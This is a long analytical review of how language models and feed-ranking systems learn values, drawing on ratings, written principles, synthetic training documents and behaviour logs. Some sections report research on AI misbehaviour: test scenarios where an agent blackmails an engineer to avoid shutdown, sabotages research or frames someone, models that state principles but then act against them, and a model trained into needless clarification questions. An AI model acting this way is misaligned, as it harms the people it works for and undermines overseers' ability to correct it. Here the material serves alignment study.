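People also reward good qualities. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, analysed the scores in PRISM, whose participants came from 74 countries. The best predictor of a high score was an automatic classifier's rating of how well reasoned and nuanced the answer was. By the paper's coefficients, a ten-point rise in that rating raised the odds that an answer would come top by about 11 per cent. (The paper reports 18 per cent, because it scales the effect linearly.) The link was stronger in conversations about controversial subjects, where one might expect people to want agreement.

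This is encouraging, but a reward based on these scores would still have problems. Toxic answers got lower scores on average, yet in controversial conversations toxicity raised an answer's odds of winning. Training on the scores could therefore produce a different model from training only on which answer won. People who wrote toxic prompts also gave toxic answers higher scores than other people did, which is a reason to be careful about training a chatbot separately for each user. Part of the preference for reasoning may be a preference for length, which mattered a great deal in the other analysis of PRISM. This analysis doesn't appear to control for length.

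PRISM's participants were also comparing answers deliberately, whereas someone who taps a heart at the end of a chat sees only one answer and has little reason to think about it. So the difference between these results and the ones on flattery may come partly from how people gave their reactions. The subject matters too, because people can judge an argument about taxes with more detachment than a quarrel with their own sister.

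People's reactions also depend on what they can see. A reader can often spot bad reasoning just by reading an answer, but would need the original article to notice that a death toll has gone from 78 to 80, and El and Zou's simulated readers didn't have it. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. That presumably wouldn't protect people from errors about things they are asking a chatbot to explain.

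A developer can also add a second reward to protect qualities that training on reactions alone could harm. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, tried this with 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*. The more engaging articles tended to be more politically slanted, even after the researchers allowed for topic. When they trained a Llama model to make articles more engaging, it also made them more slanted. A second model, trained with one goal for engagement and another for slant, made the articles more engaging without a significant change in slant.

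It did this mostly by changing features such as provocative language and one-sidedness, which had a large effect on slant and a smaller one on engagement. Increasing the weight on slant still reduced engagement somewhat. Language models and human raters judged how engaging the articles were, without data on real readers' clicks, so the result might not carry over to a live news site. Still, it suggests that much of the harm from training on engagement is avoidable when the harmful feature isn't what mainly attracts people.

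Meta's experiment with hearts fits this too. At the lower weight, the chatbot got nearly 10 per cent more hearts and lost 4 per cent in helpfulness, and Han and colleagues didn't see it repeating goodbyes. At three times the weight, the gain in hearts was about three times as large, the loss in helpfulness was four times as large, and the chatbot repeated its goodbyes. The habit is also easy to discourage, because a second reward can penalise a goodbye when the user hasn't finished talking, and few users would miss it.

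Flattery is likely to be harder to remove. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were right, so a developer can't remove the flattery without losing some of the model's appeal. A second reward can still reduce flattery, as OpenAI's primary reward apparently had before the update. But some users will probably rate the franker model lower, so the developer will need a reason other than ratings to release it.

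## What values does deliberately written text teach, and how firmly?

A developer who wants a chatbot to be franker than its users would reward has to teach frankness through something other than user feedback, usually text. Suppose the chatbot should gently tell Alice when she is in the wrong in a quarrel with her sister. It may learn some of this from ordinary writing, such as novels and advice columns where friends are honest with one another. The developer can also add example answers in which an assistant tells someone they owe an apology, or write a document explaining why flattery leaves people worse off.

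Developers use these texts differently in training. In *pretraining*, the long first stage of next-token prediction, a model learns to imitate the novel's flatterers as well as its honest friends. When developers train a model on example answers, they usually correct it only on the assistant's words, so it learns to answer as the assistant does. They can use a document of principles at several stages.

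The best-known document of this kind is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it gives reasons for the document's rules because it thinks this is more likely to produce good values, and warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document.

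Language models then use the constitution to write much more text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on machine-written reports about Claude's character and stories about admirable AI systems. Claude also drafts example answers and rewrites them with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a training method in 2024 in which a model first reasons about a request with written safety rules in its prompt. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on its reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being given them. Later, a second model, which is given the rules, grades the first model's answers.

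### Two collections of ordinary answers

Training on example answers can change a model's positions even if nobody chose the answers for their values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public collections. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, mostly for everyday tasks.

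The researchers measured values with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer's stance on the topic was supportive, neutral or opposed. A drift of 0.38 towards neutrality means the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points.

After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model became more neutral on immigration, and the shift was complete within about the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the model's neutrality (0.01) but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's habit of not taking sides, while Alpaca, like many synthetic datasets, encouraged agreement. If so, Alpaca may not have taught the model anything about immigration.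 Models trained on Alpaca also leaned towards support on other topics, as we would expect if they had simply become more agreeable.

Next came preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The researchers tried three common algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, and concluded that this stage barely changes values when developers use popular datasets. These are the changes in support for the Llama model trained on WildChat:

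| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

"Barely" fits most of these figures but not the ones for climate change, where SimPO's effect is closer to WildChat's 0.38 than to zero.

One reason for the small changes is that the chosen and rejected answers in popular datasets often take the same position and differ in style or tone. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO had no effect. PPO includes the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, and weakening that penalty let the model change more. When they marked the opposing answers as chosen, DPO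 moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference pairs can therefore teach values strongly, but the strength depends on the algorithm and on what the model has already learned.

A position is only a rough sign of a value. Someone may oppose immigration because of its effect on wages or because they dislike foreigners, and this measure treats both alike.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

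Developers would like to know what a dataset will teach a model before they train on it. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying what datasets teach because its data and intermediate versions are public. Researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage of training with 43,960 requests. Each request involved an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and the researchers ranked the values by how often the model favoured them.

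The ranking changed most when Olmo learned from example answers and from preference pairs. It changed very little during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Preference training mattered more here than in most of the runs by Bhatia and colleagues. It also undid some of the caution Olmo had learned from example answers, and the finished model gave safety-related values fairly low priority.

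A problem with these rankings is that a model can express many of the values by refusing requests. For example, the answer that best reflects respect for intellectual property is often a refusal to help with copying. A model that starts refusing more requests will therefore seem to have changed on dozens of values at once. The researchers wrote a second test with milder requests and no refusals among its example answers, but the values still tended to change together. Perhaps the models have a general level of caution that affects all of these values.

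The researchers then tried to predict the changes from the training data. For each example, they estimated which values it would push the model towards, using the model's internal activity, the adjustments that training would make, or a separate program that represents the meaning of text. They averaged these estimates over the dataset to rank the values. The predictions were usually better than chance, but the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. A general change in how often the model refuses could explain much of the success.

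In one failure, the method predicted that training on a set of preference pairs about harmful requests would make the model safer, because the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. Training made the model less safe, because even the chosen answers were less safe than those it would have given anyway. In another case, training on faulty computer code weakened some safety-related values. The program that compared meanings missed this because it detected only harmless programming questions, but the model's internal activity gave some warning.

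A related method uses *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025. They prompt a model to answer the same questions with and without a trait, such as flattery, and record its average internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector. To screen a dataset, they check whether its answers lie further along this vector than the answers the model would have given. This comparison predicted how strongly fine-tuning would bring out the trait, and could flag individual examples for removal. Using the model's own answers as the baseline also avoids the mistake with the preference pairs. The main limitation is that someone has to think of a trait before screening for it.

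### Stories about good and bad AI

Pretraining text gives a slanted picture of what people do, and it also contains a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They filtered out most of that text for one model. For a second model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems resist temptations such as avoiding shutdown, and for a third, documents in which AI systems give in. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. The researchers then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between a good action and a bad one.

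| Text about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on questions from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. But those questions had the same two-option format and covered similar dangers, so this is a fairly easy test of how far the effect generalises.

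Some of the effect survived later training, in which all the models learned from the same example answers and preference pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good AI made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. More puzzlingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI also ended up making fewer bad choices than the ordinary one.

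OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an attempt to repeat this with a model similar to o4-mini. *Midtraining* means training on further documents between pretraining and the later stages. The researchers used 230,000 of the same documents, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On the original questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. On most tests of chat, including one of compliance with the Model Spec, the two kinds of document led to similar scores, which were at least as good as those of a model trained on neither. The models' average scores on tasks they carried out as agents didn't differ significantly.

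One explanation OpenAI offers is that documents of either kind draw a model's attention to the issue, which makes good behaviour easier to learn later. This would also explain the puzzling result in *Alignment Pretraining*. If so, much of the benefit outside the original questions came from the documents' subject rather than from the AI's good conduct in them.

### Does it help to explain the reasons?

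Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods on scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. In one, the agent learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example answers:

| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
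|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

In the first set of examples, the AI always behaved well, but training on them helped only a little. To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers told Claude in its prompt to value things like honesty and openness, then deleted these instructions before training. They conclude that a model learns more from reasons than from actions alone. This is plausible, but the instructions may have improved the answers in other ways. The final rewrite also brought the whole answer closer to the constitution, so its large effect can't be attributed to the reasons alone.

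The advice examples are better evidence that the lesson generalises, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader set of tests.

Training a base model on a large collection of texts about the constitution, with many stories about admirable AI, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the texts included no blackmail scenarios. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's experiment it mostly faded. The two companies used different documents, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Neither company varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which explains the difference.

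Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a value survives unrelated training. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 examples about animal welfare, either documents or question-and-answer pairs. The documents described concern for animals as something that sensible institutions take into account, without telling the model to care about animals. Another model then graded the trained models' answers to 26 questions about animals.

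| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the first 2,500 unrelated examples removed most of the document-trained model's advantage. After that, the gap closed because the model trained on questions and answers improved, not because the document-trained model got worse. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two formats, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about animals and the questions and answers only 0.19 million. Training on the animal documents also increased compassion towards people, whom those documents never mentioned, compared with training on documents about urban density.

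Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more success with example answers than with documents. Training on example answers improved Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour on all the safety tests, including long conversations with a user who has delusions. Documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. In the early attempts, the model could list the traits that the researchers wanted but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

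### A charter and 164 counterexamples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily a few examples can override a written principle. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets out who should get each job, with rules such as giving priority to qualified crews with the fewest jobs that year. The charter never mentions cost, whereas a clerk that cares only about profit would pick the cheapest crew.

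Researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 example decisions, in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. Finally, they tested both copies on cases where the two conflicted.

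| Example decisions | Charter model follows the charter | Profit model maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the opposite motive | 13% | 46% |

The first row is good evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. But changing 164 examples overturned the documents' effect, even though the documents about the charter totalled 190 million tokens. This is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished them favoured profit. A developer's real data is unlikely to be so one-sided, but it may well contain a few hundred answers that go against the developer's principles. When the researchers included equal numbers of examples for each motive, the effect of the documents still weakened.

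In conversation, the charter model seemed unaffected by the 164 examples. It stated the rules as accurately as before and was about as likely to endorse them.

The experiment also tested whether a model applies principles that it has read about but not seen in the example decisions. The examples in this part followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Models learned those five from the examples whether or not they had read the documents. Reading the documents raised use of the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed an AI applying these two clauses. In a second setting, an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models less likely to follow four others that they had only read about.

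The type of later training also mattered. In a version of Gemma 4, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when training on example decisions came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most combinations only once and say that leading companies probably have better methods. Their results still show that asking a model whether it accepts its principles isn't enough to tell whether it will follow them.

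### What models say and what they do

The gap between what models say and what they do also appears in cases that don't involve invented charters. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats it as a gap between stated and revealed preferences, and Huang and colleagues found only a weak link between the two in their questionnaire study.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied the advice that models write in their own words, using 4,941 situations in which someone needs guidance. For each situation, a model first said which of Schwartz's ten original values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, either straight away or after reasoning in four steps, and other models judged which values the advice encouraged. A score of 1 means that the advice perfectly matched the model's stated values.

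| Model | Straight away | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In three of the four models, the match was slightly worse when the model reasoned before answering. GPT-4o often brought up values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that later training favours socially acceptable answers, though they didn't test this.

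Some of the gap comes from the scoring. If a model's stated values for advice include encouraging security, and its advice doesn't mention security, that counts as a mismatch. But a useful reply to someone choosing a college can't promote every one of those values. The automatic judges also agreed imperfectly with people, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Huang and colleagues found that four models could pick the option that best reflected a given value 88.7 per cent of the time. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, with Gemini 2.5 Pro losing 3.9 percentage points on average. The researchers call this resistance to role play, but it might also be realism, since people who strongly hold a value don't always act on it.

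A model may also attribute a value to the character it plays without stating that value as its own. When Kutasov and colleagues asked a model trained on the constitution what Claude thinks and what "you" think, they got different answers. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

### When the text teaches something else

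Training examples that are each reasonable can together teach a model an unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples in which it did so. After training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers now use a language model to look for patterns that are too common across the whole dataset before they train on it.

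Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour also spreads, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure, and rewarded an OpenAI model for showing them. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health.

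The researchers then took a model trained in this way and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than that of a model without the earlier training. This is encouraging, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so some of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that synthetic stories about good AI could lead a capable model to distrust the people who wrote them. The model might recognise the stories as fabricated because nothing else in its training data refers to them.

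### Who writes the ideals

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls the ethics of Claude's constitution "WEIRD", a social science term for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. By its count, the document has only seven absolute prohibitions, along with at least fourteen values, such as privacy and the rule of law, that Claude has to weigh against one another. A reader from another culture might accept all of these values but weigh them differently. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their list of beneficial traits doesn't settle which values AI should have, and that the question needs input from society.

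Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access Claude models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

The model that turns principles into training text also makes a difference. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three language models write documents about animal welfare from the same templates. A model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 per cent for one trained on Grok 4 Fast's. They trained only one model on each set, so chance may explain part of the difference.

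## Can a model learn endorsed values from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a developer cannot infer from a log of behaviour alone which choices users would stand by. Every method therefore has to add something to the log, such as a theory of how people choose or a few direct answers from users. Developers might still want to use the log because it covers everyone who uses an app, whereas written principles come from a few authors.

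### Clicks without regret

Suppose 10,000 people see each of two videos. A thousand of them click on video A, and 700 of those regret it. Six hundred click on video B, and 60 of those regret it.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 10% | 6% |
| Regretted it, among those who clicked | 70% | 10% |
| Clicked without regret | 3% | 5.4% |

Ranking by clicks without regret puts B first instead of A, which gets the most clicks. But the app has to ask people whether they regret a click, and many won't answer. Suppose 20 per cent of people without regrets answer the survey, but only 5 per cent of people with regrets do, perhaps because the rest have closed the app in annoyance. For A, the app gets 35 answers from people with regrets and 60 from people without, so 37 per cent of people who clicked appear to regret it. For B, it gets 3 and 108, so just under 3 per cent appear to regret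 it. The app then estimates that 6.3 per cent of people clicked on A without regret and 5.8 per cent on B, so it ranks A first again.

With these numbers, the correction fails once people without regrets are about 3.2 times as likely to answer as people with regrets. Collecting ten times as many answers would still give the wrong ranking. If people with regrets are instead more likely to answer, because they want to complain, the bias runs the other way and B's lead grows.

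People may also answer untruthfully. Alice might say she regrets a gossip video because she thinks she ought to. B should rank first only if more than 46 per cent of the people who clicked on A really regret it, so if enough of the 700 who reported regret did so only because they thought they should, ranking by clicks was better.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) notes that platforms' surveys typically reach a small subset of users, and suggests using their answers to predict everyone else's. Platforms then don't have to survey everyone, but the predictions will be biased if people who answer differ from otherwise similar people who don't.

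### Working backwards from a choice

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. Since the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders bigger bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. More data on what the owner eats would improve the pantry's predictions but wouldn't solve this problem.

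Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure only how long a sound takes to come back. To turn that time into a distance, they need a physical model of how sound travels, including how the water's temperature, pressure and salinity affect its speed. The equivalent for behaviour would be a psychological model of how wants lead to actions, which a developer could use to infer wants from actions.

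Search engines already benefit from a simple correction for bias in users' behaviour. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking, and ranking systems can now allow for it.

Inferring what people would choose on reflection is harder. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on a kind of post but rarely read it to the end, a developer has reason to distrust the clicks. But even the most deliberate behaviour in a log may be partly automatic. Suppose posts by people of the user's own race have an advantage of 6 percentage points in clicks, 4 in full reads and 3 in comments. With full reflection, the advantage might level off at 2 points or vanish. The log contains no fully considered choices, so the developer can't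 tell which without a theory of how the bias shrinks as people think more. Psychologists can usually predict the direction of an effect, but they rarely have a formula for its size.

The log may also lack the information such a theory needs. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no system for automating medical judgements that accounts for this, and the training data typically doesn't include how long the radiologist had been working.

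In 2023 they knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning in this way, so this is more a research programme than a method developers could use. They argue that even a partial model would be useful. A pantry that treated a taste for vegetables as genuine and rapid consumption of Doritos as ambiguous could stock only small bags of Doritos until it had better evidence.

### Who comes back, and when

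The two-system model of scrolling suggests that opening an app is usually a more considered decision than staying on it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, therefore try to infer what is useful to people from their return visits. People also reopen apps on impulse, so the researchers assume that a visit makes further visits more likely in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, while the pull of having found something useful fades slowly. At a time *s* after a visit, that visit adds this much to the rate of new ones:

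$$\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 s} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 s}$$

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the useful pull. Each α is the average number of extra visits that its pull directly causes, and each β is the rate at which that pull fades.

Suppose time is measured in days and the rates are 4 for impulse and 1 for usefulness, as in most of the paper's simulations. An evening of game clips causes 0.4 extra visits through impulse and 0.1 through usefulness, and an evening of science clips does the reverse. Each causes half a visit on average, so a count of visits can't distinguish them. The method instead uses the timing of the visits, since 77 per cent of those caused by game clips come within 12 hours, compared with 49 per cent of those caused by science clips.

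The method needs a lot of data, including the date of each person's visits and a description of what they saw each time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two pulls if they fade at different rates and the content varies sufficiently. The proof also requires that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. A feed that updates after every visit breaks this condition.

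Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking items by estimated usefulness gave these users the most utility possible. Ranking by usefulness and impulse together gave little more than half as much, even when usefulness and impulse conflicted only mildly. One experiment used 1,024 runs of 1,000 visits each for a single user. A real person who opened the app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if the app could identify those people.

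When both pulls faded at the same rate, the method couldn't separate them. This is a serious weakness, because a habit can last for years. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction, and someone who has opened the same app every night since 2019 might look like a person who finds it useful. The method could also make the opposite error. If an app completely answers Alice's question about her tax return, she has no reason to come back until next year. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return go together. They expect their method to be right more often than one based on engagement, but nobody has shown this with real users.

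The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using the list of accounts a person follows, because choosing whom to follow also takes some thought. The study of X partly supports this, since users followed accounts that broadly shared their values.

### One button as a key to the log

Some logs contain a few clear statements of what people want. Twitter once let users press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used this button to interpret the other reactions in three days of data from millions of users. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value. They call such a reaction an *anchor* because it ties the rest of the log to something the user has said.

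Suppose, for example, that 2 per cent of people who don't value a notification press the button, and nobody else does. If 1.4 per cent of the people who click on a notification then press the button, 70 per cent of those who clicked (1.4 divided by 2) didn't value it, so clicking would be a bad sign.

That conclusion is too hasty, because people often have to open something before they know that they dislike it. If 4 per cent of the disappointed clickers press the button, the same 1.4 per cent implies that only 35 per cent of clickers didn't value the notification. Milli and colleagues made this mistake at first. These are the model's estimates of the chance that someone valued a notification, given one reaction to it, before and after they added the missing link between opening a notification and pressing the button:

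| Reaction | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The starting assumption was 50 per cent, so without the link most reactions counted as evidence *against* value. The corrected model also learned that a long session in the app was a better sign when the notification had brought the user there (91 per cent) than when they were already in the app (64 per cent). Feeds usually add up weighted reactions, which can't capture a combination like that.

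The method needs the full log, a reliable anchor and a correct diagram of which reactions lead to which. It also used notifications that Twitter had sent at random. To estimate how value affects opening and clicking, Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They call this approach rough and warn that an algorithm built to get clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. If it does, the model will wrongly count some of those extra clicks as evidence that users valued the notifications.

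The 93 per cent for replies is also doubtful. The paper mentions that people reply to tweets in anger, and an angry user who enjoys the argument has no reason to press "See less often". An anchor can reveal only the kinds of dislike that make people use it. A like would be a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its estimates were plausible, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They describe better checks, such as comparing the estimates with survey answers or seeing whether more users complain or leave after the change, but report no results from them.

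### Asking again later

The button still records an opinion formed within seconds, which may be too early to judge a chatbot's advice. Someone who rates advice straight away is rating how well they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. A chatbot that tells a shopper a television has a feature it lacks may get a good rating that day, but would get a bad one once the television arrived.

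Waiting until a buyer has the television before asking for a rating is slow. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues described a faster method called *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model writes out what would plausibly happen next and the rater reads this before giving a rating. They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Chatbots trained on these ratings served users better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, including when people were the judges.

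Real hindsight requires an app to link each answer to its consequences and reach the same person again, perhaps weeks later. A simulator avoids this follow-up, but it must have or infer the relevant facts. If it wrongly infers that the television has the feature, the rater will read that the customer was satisfied, when a real customer would find the feature missing.

Neither version helps much with harms that people never discover, such as the false beliefs in the study of Claude's conversations. Ratings given in hindsight also depend partly on luck, since a sensible restaurant recommendation will get a poor rating if the chef was ill that night. Waiting longer also gives unhappy users more time to leave, which makes the problem with the two videos worse.

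### Feeds built from what people say

Two recent studies built feeds directly from people's stated values instead of inferring them from behaviour. They show whether people can turn their values into a ranking, which a model would also have to do.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked Americans' own X feeds. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and each user had a weight from −1 to 1 for every value. A post's position depended on the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. If Alice gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 3 points.

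In the first experiment, 141 people filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds. One feed used X's ranking, and the other ranked posts by one of the person's most important values. People identified the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The rate was 90 per cent when the value was caring, but 47 per cent, no better than chance, when it was conformity between people.

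In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.39 on average. So people's general values are related to what they want in a feed, but an app couldn't simply replace one with the other.

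The order of posts in these 47 people's feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because sorting posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement would also give a correlation near zero. People can also recognise a feed without wanting it. Each person took part in a single session, and the researchers didn't measure how much anyone would use the new feed, if at all.

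In the other study, Kim and colleagues held follow-up interviews with the 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had reacted to a mock feed and divided coins among posts. Participants designed a news feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values the feed should serve, ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts, and then compared the result with the same posts ranked by total engagement.

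Participants ranked trustworthy sources higher than the engagement ranking did. Judging by their comments, most were more satisfied with their own feeds. They talked most about balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, although the researchers had chosen the 15 posts to cover both sides.

Four participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two did it on purpose, because they imagined themselves working for a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so a system that faithfully followed their choices would not have given them the feed they wanted.

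They were comparing feeds they had made themselves with a crude, unpersonalised alternative, which probably made their own look better. This study didn't measure effects on use either. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, where people were less likely to choose an article that matched their ideal preferences than one that matched their actual preferences.

### Flattering portraits and lost clicks

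A feed built from Alice's sliders may reflect the person she would like to be. Kim and colleagues had participants design for somebody else partly to avoid this, since people have less reason to make an invented stranger look good. But participants could then base their choices on what they thought was good for other people. One left out a post on a dark subject because the invented reader didn't need to deal with it, though the participant might well have read it.

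More reflection by users won't necessarily make their feeds less hostile, either. In their later audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues raised the possibility that people still prefer divisive posts after thinking about it, and the feeds they built from users' ratings kept most of the attacks on the other political side. A method that correctly learns endorsed values will supply such attacks to anyone who still wants them after reflection.

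Companies have a simpler objection, which is that an app loses 40 per cent of its clicks if it shows video B instead of A. Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that companies admit they often optimise for engagement because it improves retention and other business measures. He adds that optimising for engagement conflicts with quality in many cases. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an experiment that moved posts with anti-democratic attitudes down the feed and found no measurable drop in engagement. A company might also accept fewer clicks if people came back more often, though it would have to run the new ranking for months to find out whether they did.

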